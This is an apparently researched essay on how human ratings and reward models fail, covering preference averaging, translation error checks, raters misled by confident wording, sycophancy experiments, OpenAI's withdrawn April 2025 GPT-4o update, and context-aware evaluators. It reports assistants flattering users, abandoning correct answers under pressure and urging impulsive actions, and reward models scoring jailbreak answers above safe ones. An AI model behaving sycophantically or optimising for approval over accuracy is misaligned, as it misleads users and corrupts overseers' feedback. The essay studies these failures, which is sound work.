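The reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A generator trained on that score will move towards pictures like A, although B is worth almost twice as much on average. Most users gain slightly, while the rest get a picture they can't use. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out this information, which a minority badly needs.

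No training method can solve this with the same data. Suppose the 40% had valued A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. They would still have chosen B, so the dataset would be identical, but A would now have the higher mean, 0.52 against 0.50. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of the mean values from choices alone.

Average ratings do better on this point. If the users had reported their values as scores, a model trained to predict the scores would have learned 0.36 and 0.70, and ranked B higher. But this works only if a 1 from one person means the same as a 1 from another, and it gives more influence to people who hold extreme opinions or exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the opposite bias in standard reward learning: under certain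 assumptions, the model learns a weighted average of users' preferences, with smaller weights for people whose preferences are strong.

The Borda count and the mean normally rank items in the same order if the differences between raters are random and about the same for every item. The rankings can differ when some items divide people much more than others.

With more than two items, the winner can also depend on what else is in the dataset. If somebody adds a picture C, a slightly worse copy of B, the 60% rank the pictures A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B wins 40% of its choices against A and all of its choices against C, so its Borda count is 0.7 against 0.6 for A, and the reward model will now prefer B. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats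 every other option head to head. Here the result happens to suit the people who need the signs, but only because of the near-duplicate. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before they train the model, which can change the winner again. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an item beats and ignores the margins. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A now wins. Wang and colleagues labelled each of their 30,000 video pairs by majority vote among three people. If 60% of the public prefers one video, a panel of three will favour the other about 35% of the time, and the label shows neither the split nor how many people would have accepted either video.

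### Keeping every score

The simplest remedy is to publish all the ratings. Seufert points out that five counts per item are enough to reconstruct the whole distribution, and anyone who wants the mean can calculate it from them. The counts distinguish ten 3s from five 1s and five 5s, which have the same mean. They also show what share of people rated an item Poor or worse, a figure that doesn't depend on how far apart the rating labels are assumed to be.

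Keeping each rater's scores together under an anonymous number is better still, because separate counts for each picture don't show whether the same people disliked both. Suppose ten people rate two pictures, and each picture gets five 1s and five 5s. Offering the pictures as alternatives satisfies everyone if the five people who disliked one loved the other, but it helps nobody if the same five disliked both.

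A model can estimate how much people disagree even when a dataset contains only their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. They used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the more harmless, but they did not give the models the criterion behind each choice. When they trained one version of the model on the helpfulness choices alone, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness choices alone, but only 53% for both sets combined. This drop showed that the combined data lacked information that affected the raters' choices.

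The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers used the low end of each answer's range as its score, the better of their two versions did so for 13%. That version required no new labels, and it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts only slightly less often than the ordinary model (66% against 68%).

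But the range of scores doesn't show why people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that, ideally, one would train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them deliberately. That is possible only if someone has recorded which question each rater was answering. Similarly, if a picture gets five 1s and five 5s, the scores might come from shopkeepers and film-makers who want it for different purposes, or from people who disagree about the colours. Somebody has to ask the raters what they wanted the picture for and what they disliked about it.

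## What error checks find in content that people rated highly

Raters can only give reasons for what they noticed. If fifteen people explain their scores for the street scene but none of them reads the neon signs, none of their explanations will mention the lettering.

Comparing ratings with a separate check of the content reveals errors that high average ratings don't reflect. It can help to separate two causes, because they have different remedies. Researchers need to keep more of what each person reported if raters see an error but averaging the ratings hides it. If raters never see the error, only better checking will help, which requires more skill, more time or a narrower question.

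### Translation

Researchers in machine translation have made these comparisons for years, mostly with data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which ranks competing systems. Its raters used to give each translated segment, usually a sentence or two, a score from 0 to 100. In some older tests, raters saw every sentence in isolation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that these raters could not spot errors that appear only across sentences, such as a person who is "he" in one line and "she" in the next.

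*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT 2020 using a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It covered 1,418 news segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. For each language pair, six professional translators read the segments within their documents, marked up to five errors in each, and recorded each error's type and whether it was major or minor. A major error counted for 5 points, most minor errors for 1, and a hopelessly garbled segment for 25. Three translators marked each segment, and its score was the average of their totals.

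The team also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals give the same translations a plain score from 0 to 6, with the document in view. For Chinese to English, the crowd barely distinguished human translations from machine ones, giving the two human translations 5.09 and 5.03 and the machine translations between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals who marked errors counted about 3.5 error points per segment in the human translations and between 5.0 and 5.9 in the machine ones. The rank correlation between the crowd's order and the error-based order, calculated from the published rankings, is only 0.32. WMT's original ratings did even worse, ranking the one human translation they covered last of nine.

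The professionals' plain scores, however, put the systems in almost the same order as the error marks did. Two neighbouring systems swapped places in German, and two tied in English. Averaging three single scores was therefore good enough to rank the systems when the raters could recognise the errors, so averaging was not the main problem.

Crowd workers did better on German, where the rank correlation with the error marks was 0.90. But they ranked a heavily paraphrased human translation fifth, behind two machine translations, while both groups of professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

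For individual segments, the professionals' scores and the error marks agreed much less, with a correlation of about 0.5 by Kendall's tau. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between two groups of people. The plain scores may be enough to choose a system, but a developer who wants to find the faulty sentence needs the error marks.

WMT has since made error marking its normal practice. Most of its annotators now use Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler relative of MQM. They highlight each faulty passage, grade it major or minor, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators marked translations of whole documents, using ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair, but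 did considerably worse when people judged it.

The 2026 evaluation marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). About half are major. The released data include each error's location and severity, but the field for error type is empty, so users can't tell from the data whether an error is a false statement or a clumsy phrase.

People asked to mark errors may miss some of them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-examined 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 test, each with eight Russian translations. One group of in-house annotators used ESA, much as the original annotators did, but had to meet stricter language requirements. Another group, 13 professional translators, used a more detailed method with five grades of severity.

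| | WMT annotators | In-house annotators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | ESA | ESA | Detailed marking |
| Median time per translation of a segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The translation system Dubformer had the highest average in the original WMT ratings of these segments, at 90 out of 100. WMT's annotators marked errors worth 1.2 points per segment in its translations, but the professional translators found errors worth 8.2 points per segment, equivalent to one major error and three minor ones.

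Most of the increase came from changing the annotators, since the in-house group found five times as many errors with nearly the same method. The WMT annotators had either not seen most of the errors or not had time to mark them. Averaging more people's scores helped much less. When three in-house annotators instead of one covered each segment, the averages became steadier, but Popov and colleagues could not distinguish any additional systems.

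There is no definitive list of errors to check against, so some of the extra marks may be matters of taste. The in-house annotators marked only 52% of the errors that the translators marked, and the translators marked 65% of the in-house annotators' errors. The study also covers only one language pair, and most of its authors work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight and ranked in the middle. But the translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the translators marked. Two automatic error detectors found 33% and 44% of the translators' errors, which suggests that software can already find more than people who spend half a minute on each translation.

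A second review seems to improve even skilled annotators' work. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), expert annotators reviewed existing error marks, some made by people and some by software, and improved the quality of both.

### Confident wording

Translation annotators can compare a translation with the original text, but people who rate a chatbot's answer often have to look the facts up. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how often crowd workers notice factual errors.

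In their first experiment, the researchers used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest came from the source datasets. One group of workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the average overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. False statements and statements that misrepresented the user's request had much smaller effects.

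The workers who gave only overall scores may have missed the false statements or not minded them. The workers who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end, and for almost every kind of error, their scores were more closely related to the errors than the first group's were. Having to look for errors changed how people judged the text, which suggests that the first group had missed at least some of the false statements.

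The second experiment covered 1,500 texts. Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, or gave them no instruction about style. Crowd workers checked the results for errors, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

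| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the authoritative texts were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious texts contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 texts per instruction and knew what they were testing for, but sampling error is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference for the authoritative texts. The crowd workers were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two texts. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, they had less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in both.

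Combining the workers' answers may have made the shortfall worse. In the first experiment, Hosking's team recorded an error only if most of a text's four annotations included it, with a tie counting as half, and they used a similar procedure in the second. Suppose each worker has a 25% chance of noticing a false statement. The chance that at least one of four notices it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. But the chance that three or four notice it is 5%, and ties add another 11 percentage points, so the combined data would contain about 16% of the errors. If only one worker looked something up and found it false, the error would usually go unrecorded.

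Keeping every worker's answers would therefore have recovered some of the missing errors. It wouldn't have removed the effect of tone, because the researchers combined answers the same way for cautious and authoritative texts. Removing that effect would have required people with the time and knowledge to check the claims.

Across the texts, ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. A reward model trained on those scores would probably score confident answers higher, and a generator trained with it could come to sound more confident without becoming more accurate.

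### Assistants that agree with the user

People also respond to whether an assistant agrees with them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or endorses their views when an honest answer would be more useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. They told a "soft" sycophant to be supportive and disagree very gently, and a "hard" one to agree even if that meant sacrificing accuracy. The baseline version had no such instructions.

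The researchers first ran all four versions of the model on published tests. The versions did equally well on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge in which nobody argues with the model. They differed greatly on TruthfulQA, where the model answered a question and then faced a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. In another test, the researchers described the same personal conflict from each side and counted how often the model told both parties that they were in the right.

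In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each talked with one version of the assistant about three proposals: stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns show the difference from the objective version, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA, after pressure | Sided with both parties | Respect | Satisfaction |
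|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that best withstood pressure got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and participants trusted it less than the baseline. Ratings of the other three versions did not differ significantly, although their accuracy under pressure ranged from about 60% to under 9%. A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the most reliable version and could not have told which of the others was least reliable.

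Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and the frequency did not differ significantly between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. This could be one reason they liked the objective version less, although the evidence for an overall difference in lost confidence was borderline after correction for the number of tests.

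In the second study, 198 other participants wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from the assistant. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other versions. Another language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without information about which version the writer had used. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points after revision, and the final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The sycophantic feedback did no measurable harm, perhaps because the emails were easy to write.

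Naveed and Fain did not check the conversations that people rated. They measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy debates that have no correct answer, so the study can't show that people approve of false answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have objected mainly to how the objective version expressed disagreement.

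Measuring the assistant's reliability took a separate test, because better averaging of the ratings could not have revealed it. The participants had no factual errors to notice, and someone who enjoys a discussion of the four-day week can't tell from it whether the assistant would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Detailed reasons for each rating might have separated the effect of tone from that of agreement, but not measured reliability.

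### Images and video

Some faults in pictures, such as a hand with too many fingers, should be easier to notice because people don't need to look anything up. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected judgements on about 18,000 generated images from the Pick-a-Pic preference dataset. Three people examined each image. They clicked on any spot that looked implausible or did not match the prompt, selected the words in the prompt that the image failed to depict, and then gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, attractiveness and overall quality. For the street scene, an annotator could click on the gibberish signs and select the word "bustling".

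The researchers estimated that only about 10% of the images in Pick-a-Pic were free of implausible details and other visible faults. Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen the better of two images. If each image appeared in one pair, at most 20% of the pairs included a flawless image, so at least 80% of the chosen images had visible faults.

PickScore, an evaluator trained on such choices from Pick-a-Pic, learned little about these faults. Liang and colleagues tested it on about 1,000 images. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the annotators' ratings for match with the prompt, but only 0.03 with their ratings for plausibility. The test put PickScore at a disadvantage, because it was trained to choose between images made from the same prompt and here had to rank images made from many different prompts. But that doesn't explain why it did so much worse on plausibility than on match with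 the prompt.

Averaging can't be the explanation either, because the plausibility ratings were averages of three people's scores. A standard image network trained on those averages reached a rank correlation of 0.49 with the ratings of new images, and the team's own model reached 0.68. People noticed the faults when asked about them, and the averages kept enough of that information for a model to learn from, but the dataset of choices had not included the question. This supports the earlier suspicion that plain average ratings, collected on the right images with the right questions, would fix much of what critics blame on averaging.

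How the team combined the annotations affected which faults stayed in the data. They took a majority vote on the prompt words, so a missing object was left out of the data if only one of three people noticed it. But they averaged the three people's maps of marked spots, so a fault that only one person clicked on still showed up as a fainter patch.

More recent work on video compares overall quality scores with answers to specific questions. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the typical failure as a beautifully rendered apple that leaves its branch and accelerates upwards. They gave 11 video generators a starting image and an instruction for each of 436 test cases. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then answered five to seven questions per case about what happened in the video, and a language model compared its answers with the correct ones. Qwen3.5-27B also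 rated each video for reasoning (whether the right thing happened), consistency over time and attractiveness.

The overall rankings from the two methods mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 calculated from the published scores. They differ more within particular kinds of video. For scenes about people, Kling had the highest quality score of the 11 generators but came fifth on the questions. For videos that had to preserve information such as text or data, Seedance 2.0 came first on the questions and fifth on quality. Both sets of scores come from software, which may misread a video, so they are weaker evidence than expert marking. But the same model processed the videos for both tests, so the differences probably come more from the questions than from how well the model could read the videos.

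Averaging scores for different qualities can hide errors. Wu and colleagues calculate the quality score as 40% reasoning, 30% consistency and 30% attractiveness. Suppose the video of the apple falling upward gets 1 for reasoning and 5 for each of the others. It scores 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.4. A jerky, dull video in which the apple falls properly might get 5, 2 and 2, and lose with 3.2. The team used the same weights to turn ratings from 15 trained people into about 6,000 preference pairs for testing automatic evaluators. The dataset could therefore record the first video as the winner even if an annotator noticed the impossible fall and gave it the lowest mark for reasoning. Publishing the three scores separately would solve this without further checking.

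*Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that allows a more direct comparison with human judgement. Its 33 annotators rated 20,000 generated videos of people for spatial quality, temporal quality and match with the prompt, and also answered yes-or-no questions suited to each kind of video. Researchers can therefore count how often a highly rated video fails its question.

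### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, trained partly on users' approval. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 28 April the company had begun to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

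In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

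OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. It also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were therefore one likely cause among several.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. The standard automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

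A thumbs-up does not record whether the user liked the answer because it was correct or because it was flattering. Asking users to give a reason for each rating might have helped, but only if they recognised the flattery, and people who enjoy being told they are right may not consider it a fault. The expert testers did notice that something was wrong, but the company gave their concerns too little weight.

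Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern checking. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or hallucination even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider a trial phase in which volunteers could comment before a release. OpenAI still planned to use approval as a signal, and said in its first account that it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might catch flattery that users tire of but would miss false answers they never discover.

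## What changes when the judge knows what the user wanted

An answer can contain no errors and still be wrong for the person who asked. If someone asks a chatbot whether coffee is good for them, a correct paragraph about antioxidants and alertness is little use to a person with high blood pressure. Raters usually don't know who asked, so each has to imagine someone, and they may imagine different people.

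Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested what happens when judges get a description of the user. They sampled 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test chatbots. GPT-4o classified 76% of these queries as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing something essential, like a question about the best team in "the league". (A query could belong to several types.)

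Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. The models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions per query, each with a set of possible answers. The questions about a five-day itinerary in Switzerland covered the budget, the traveller's favourite activities and whether anyone else was coming. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent, to describe an imaginary user. When 251 people checked the contexts for 154 queries, majorities considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

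The researchers compared three pairs of chatbots under three conditions. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it. In the third, both had it. Three people compared each pair's responses to 100 queries in each condition, for a total of 2,700 human judgements. Five language models judged the full set of queries, and no model judged a pair that included its own responses.

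### Agreement and winners

The first table shows how far the judges agreed with each other. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase over the condition without context.

| Judges | Who had the context | GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nobody | 70.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| People | Judges only | 75.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
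| People | Judges and chatbots | 76.0% | 74.7%* | 74.3% |
| Models | Nobody | 68.0% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| Models | Judges only | 78.3%* | 74.6%* | 81.0%* |
| Models | Judges and chatbots | 74.5%* | 74.9%* | 75.9%* |

Agreement rose in every comparison, but only one of the six increases among human judges was statistically significant. All six were significant among the model judges, which judged many more queries.

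These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. For each query, the researchers took the share of judges who chose the most popular verdict. Three people choosing at random between two verdicts would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if a tie were a third, equally likely verdict. For five judges, the figures are 69% and 56%. The human judges therefore agreed only weakly, even with context, and their figures can't be compared directly with the models'.

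The second table gives the share of queries on which the majority preferred each chatbot, with the first-named chatbot first. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Who had the context | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini | Nobody | 40.2–48.8 | 39.1–53.0 |
| | Judges only | 40.9–50.5 | 53.7–46.0 |
| | Judges and chatbots | 52.8–33.0 | 68.1–31.8 |
| Claude v Llama | Nobody | 58.8–37.5 | 47.4–47.1 |
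| | Judges only | 45.9–36.5 | 44.9–54.6 |
| | Judges and chatbots | 55.6–24.4 | 75.3–24.5 |
| Gemma v Jamba | Nobody | 38.8–54.1 | 55.2–39.2 |
| | Judges only | 36.7–50.0 | 46.7–52.9 |
| | Judges and chatbots | 49.4–34.5 | 63.9–35.9 |

Malaviya and colleagues found that context can flip the ranking of two models, but their main result combines the effect of context on the judges with its effect on the responses. When only the judges saw the context and the responses stayed the same, human judges kept the same favourite in all three pairs. Model judges changed their favourite in all three, although Claude and Llama had been nearly tied without context.

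People's preferences between chatbots changed only when the chatbots had the context too. GPT-4o then overtook Gemini, and Gemma overtook Jamba. But people were now reading different responses. GPT-4o may have been better than Gemini at tailoring an answer to a described user, so the change doesn't show that raters had misjudged the generic answers. The numbers are also small. GPT-4o lost by 33 queries to 40 without context and won by 48 to 30 with it, and the first margin could easily be chance.

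The study gives little evidence that human judges choose the wrong chatbot when they rate a fixed set of responses without context. Context may still have changed many individual verdicts. If it shifts ten verdicts to Gemini and ten others to GPT-4o, the totals don't change. Different people judged each condition, so we can't tell from the totals how often this happened.

The model judges probably reacted more strongly because of their instructions. When the models had no context, the researchers asked them which response was better. When they had context, the researchers told them to check whether each response took account of every follow-up answer, and to choose the one that met more of the requirements. This is close to counting the requirements each response meets, and the two counts are rarely equal. The models' ties fell from 6–8% of queries to less than 1%.

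People also had to check each requirement before they gave an overall preference, but they could still decide that both responses were good enough. With context, they declared ties more often in five of the six comparisons. The experiment would have needed another group of judges, using a checklist with nothing about the user, to separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of working through a list.

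### Reasons of style and reasons of content

The judges also explained their preferences in their own words. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about the surface of a response (clarity, formatting, tone, length) and those about its content (relevance, correctness, completeness, fit with the context). The share of explanations about surface fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when the judges had the context.

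The shift from style toward content is encouraging, since people tend to rely on style when they have little else to judge by. But the procedure itself produced part of the shift. "Fit with the context" counts as a content reason, and judges who saw no context could hardly give it. The model judges also had instructions to mention which parts of the context the winning response had handled better. Given that prompting, a shift of 5 to 7 points is fairly small.

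A response written without context still suits some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different kinds of user. The answers seemed to suit people with a basic knowledge of the subject better than experts, and to favour Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users. The rank correlation between human ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is shaky.

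These chatbots all date from 2024, so the comparison between them is out of date. The imaginary users are a more lasting limitation, because no real person had those nine answers in mind when typing the query. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used real users. Ninety people in China chatted with assistants about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills, and rated the replies from 1 to 5 as they went. The researchers tested automatic evaluators on 6,474 of these replies. One evaluator, built on the small language model Qwen3-8B, was first given a summary of how the same person had rated replies on other subjects.

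The scores from the judge given a summary of the user had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the user's own, compared with 0.16 for the best judge that used the same model without information about the user. But reusing the user's score for a similar earlier reply reached 0.35, so most of the gain in correlation probably comes from knowing whether the user rates generously or harshly. The summary helped more with finding replies that had disappointed the user. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, the judge with the summary scored 0.37, compared with 0.24 for reusing old scores and 0.30 for the best generic judge. Even the best of these results leaves most of a real user's satisfaction unexplained.

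### Tests in which the right answer reverses

An evaluator can do well on an ordinary benchmark while ignoring the context, because the better answer is often better for nearly everyone. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) introduces a dataset designed to rule this out. Each prompt comes with two answers and two contexts, and the better answer in one context is the worse answer in the other. An evaluator that ignores the context must give the same verdict both times, so it scores exactly 50%.

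In one example, a student wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the second is better if it is for a business competition.

The context takes one of two forms. "Criteria" state directly what matters, for instance that the essay should consider the economic impact, while "scenarios" describe the situation and leave the evaluator to infer what matters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which has more than 20,000 entries. People who judged samples of 100 agreed with the dataset's labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios, so the questions are easy for people.

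| Evaluator | No context | Criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after context training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 75% on the scenarios it had helped to write. Following a stated criterion was evidently easier than working out what a nutrition student needs.

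The result in the last row is strong, but the training and test questions came from the same process. A separate dataset, built around different instructions to the chatbot, is a fairer test. On that dataset, the training raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 79%, a smaller gain than in the last row.

On Preference Bench, an older dataset that also supplies a context for each comparison, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the context and 86.0% with it. The difference is so small that the test can't show whether an evaluator uses the context.

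Pitis and colleagues also gave evaluators perverse instructions, saying that they wanted examples of bad answers and that poor responses should get higher ratings. An evaluator that followed these instructions would mostly disagree with the original labels. On Preference Bench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with those labels 87% of the time, about as often as without the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 31%, so it followed the instructions much better, though still not fully.

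Real evaluators rarely get a paragraph about the user, so they have to guess. The paper gives a simple bound on the resulting error. Let Δ be how much better answer A is than answer B for a user in the true context c, and let Δ̂ be the evaluator's estimate. If the evaluator assumes the context ĉ, then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the evaluator would make if it knew the context. The second is the error added by guessing the context wrong. Suppose the street scene with gibberish lettering is worth 2.5 points less to the shopkeeper who wants a neon sign than the one with legible signs. An evaluator that knew about her shop might estimate a difference of −2, an error of 0.5. If it instead assumes she is making a film and estimates +0.5, the wrong guess adds 2.5, for a total error of 3.

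The second term seems to matter a good deal in practice. For 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots, the researchers had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. These guesses raised the context-trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, but the context it wrote may then have revealed that choice.

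Past choices are a more legitimate source of clues. In an experiment with five invented users, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each one from a sample of their preferences. The trained model agreed with the users' other preferences 53% of the time without a profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the users' preferences, so real people would probably be harder to predict. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator can recover some of the hidden context that ordinary reward models average over.

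### Evaluators that keep their own standards

Newer models still don't adjust to some kinds of context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models that decide whether a user's request is safe. What counts as safe depends on context. A journalist may need to describe drug use in detail, for instance, while the operator of a general chatbot may want to forbid such descriptions.

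The first experiment was about missing knowledge. The researchers collected 194 prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, around when the models' training data ended. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among the prompts, the judges' performance hardly changed.

The second experiment gave the judges new policies. One treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a request for help with self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, following these policies required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average.

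The judges had understood the policies well enough. When the researchers kept the same definitions but renamed "safe" and "unsafe" as classes 1 and 2, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most also followed an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models misjudged 15% to 45% of the truly harmful prompts by that policy's standards. During training, the judges seem to have learned a strong idea of what "unsafe" means, and an instruction in the prompt only partly overrides it.

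Standard tests would not reveal this, because the judges applied the ordinary policy just as accurately when it was left out of the prompt. A company that adds its own rules to the prompt and then tests the judge on conventional examples may see excellent results even if the judge is applying different rules. Resistance to new rules can be a deliberate safeguard, though, because a safety judge that accepts any redefinition of "unsafe" would be easy to abuse.

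### When the context is a document

In other research, "context" means the documents a chatbot should draw its answer from. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers and summaries that tests whether an evaluator can apply several criteria in a fixed order of priority.

The evaluator should first check whether the documents contain the answer. It should prefer a refusal to a made-up answer if they don't, and a proper answer to a refusal if they do. Between two proper answers, it should prefer the one that sticks to the documents, using completeness and then brevity to break ties. The benchmark has eight parts, each with about 250 pairs that isolate one of these steps for either question answering or summaries.

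Because language models often favour an answer based on its position, the researchers presented every pair in both orders. A verdict counts as correct only if the evaluator picks the right answer both times, so random guessing would score about 25%.

OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 20 models, at 55.3%. It scored 96% at preferring an answer to an unjustified refusal but only 48% at recognising a justified refusal. For conciseness in question answering it scored 15%, well below chance, which suggests that it preferred longer answers even though the instructions favoured the shorter one. Telling the models exactly which criterion applied to each pair helped only a little. Many errors occurred because the models chose a different winner when the order of the answers changed.

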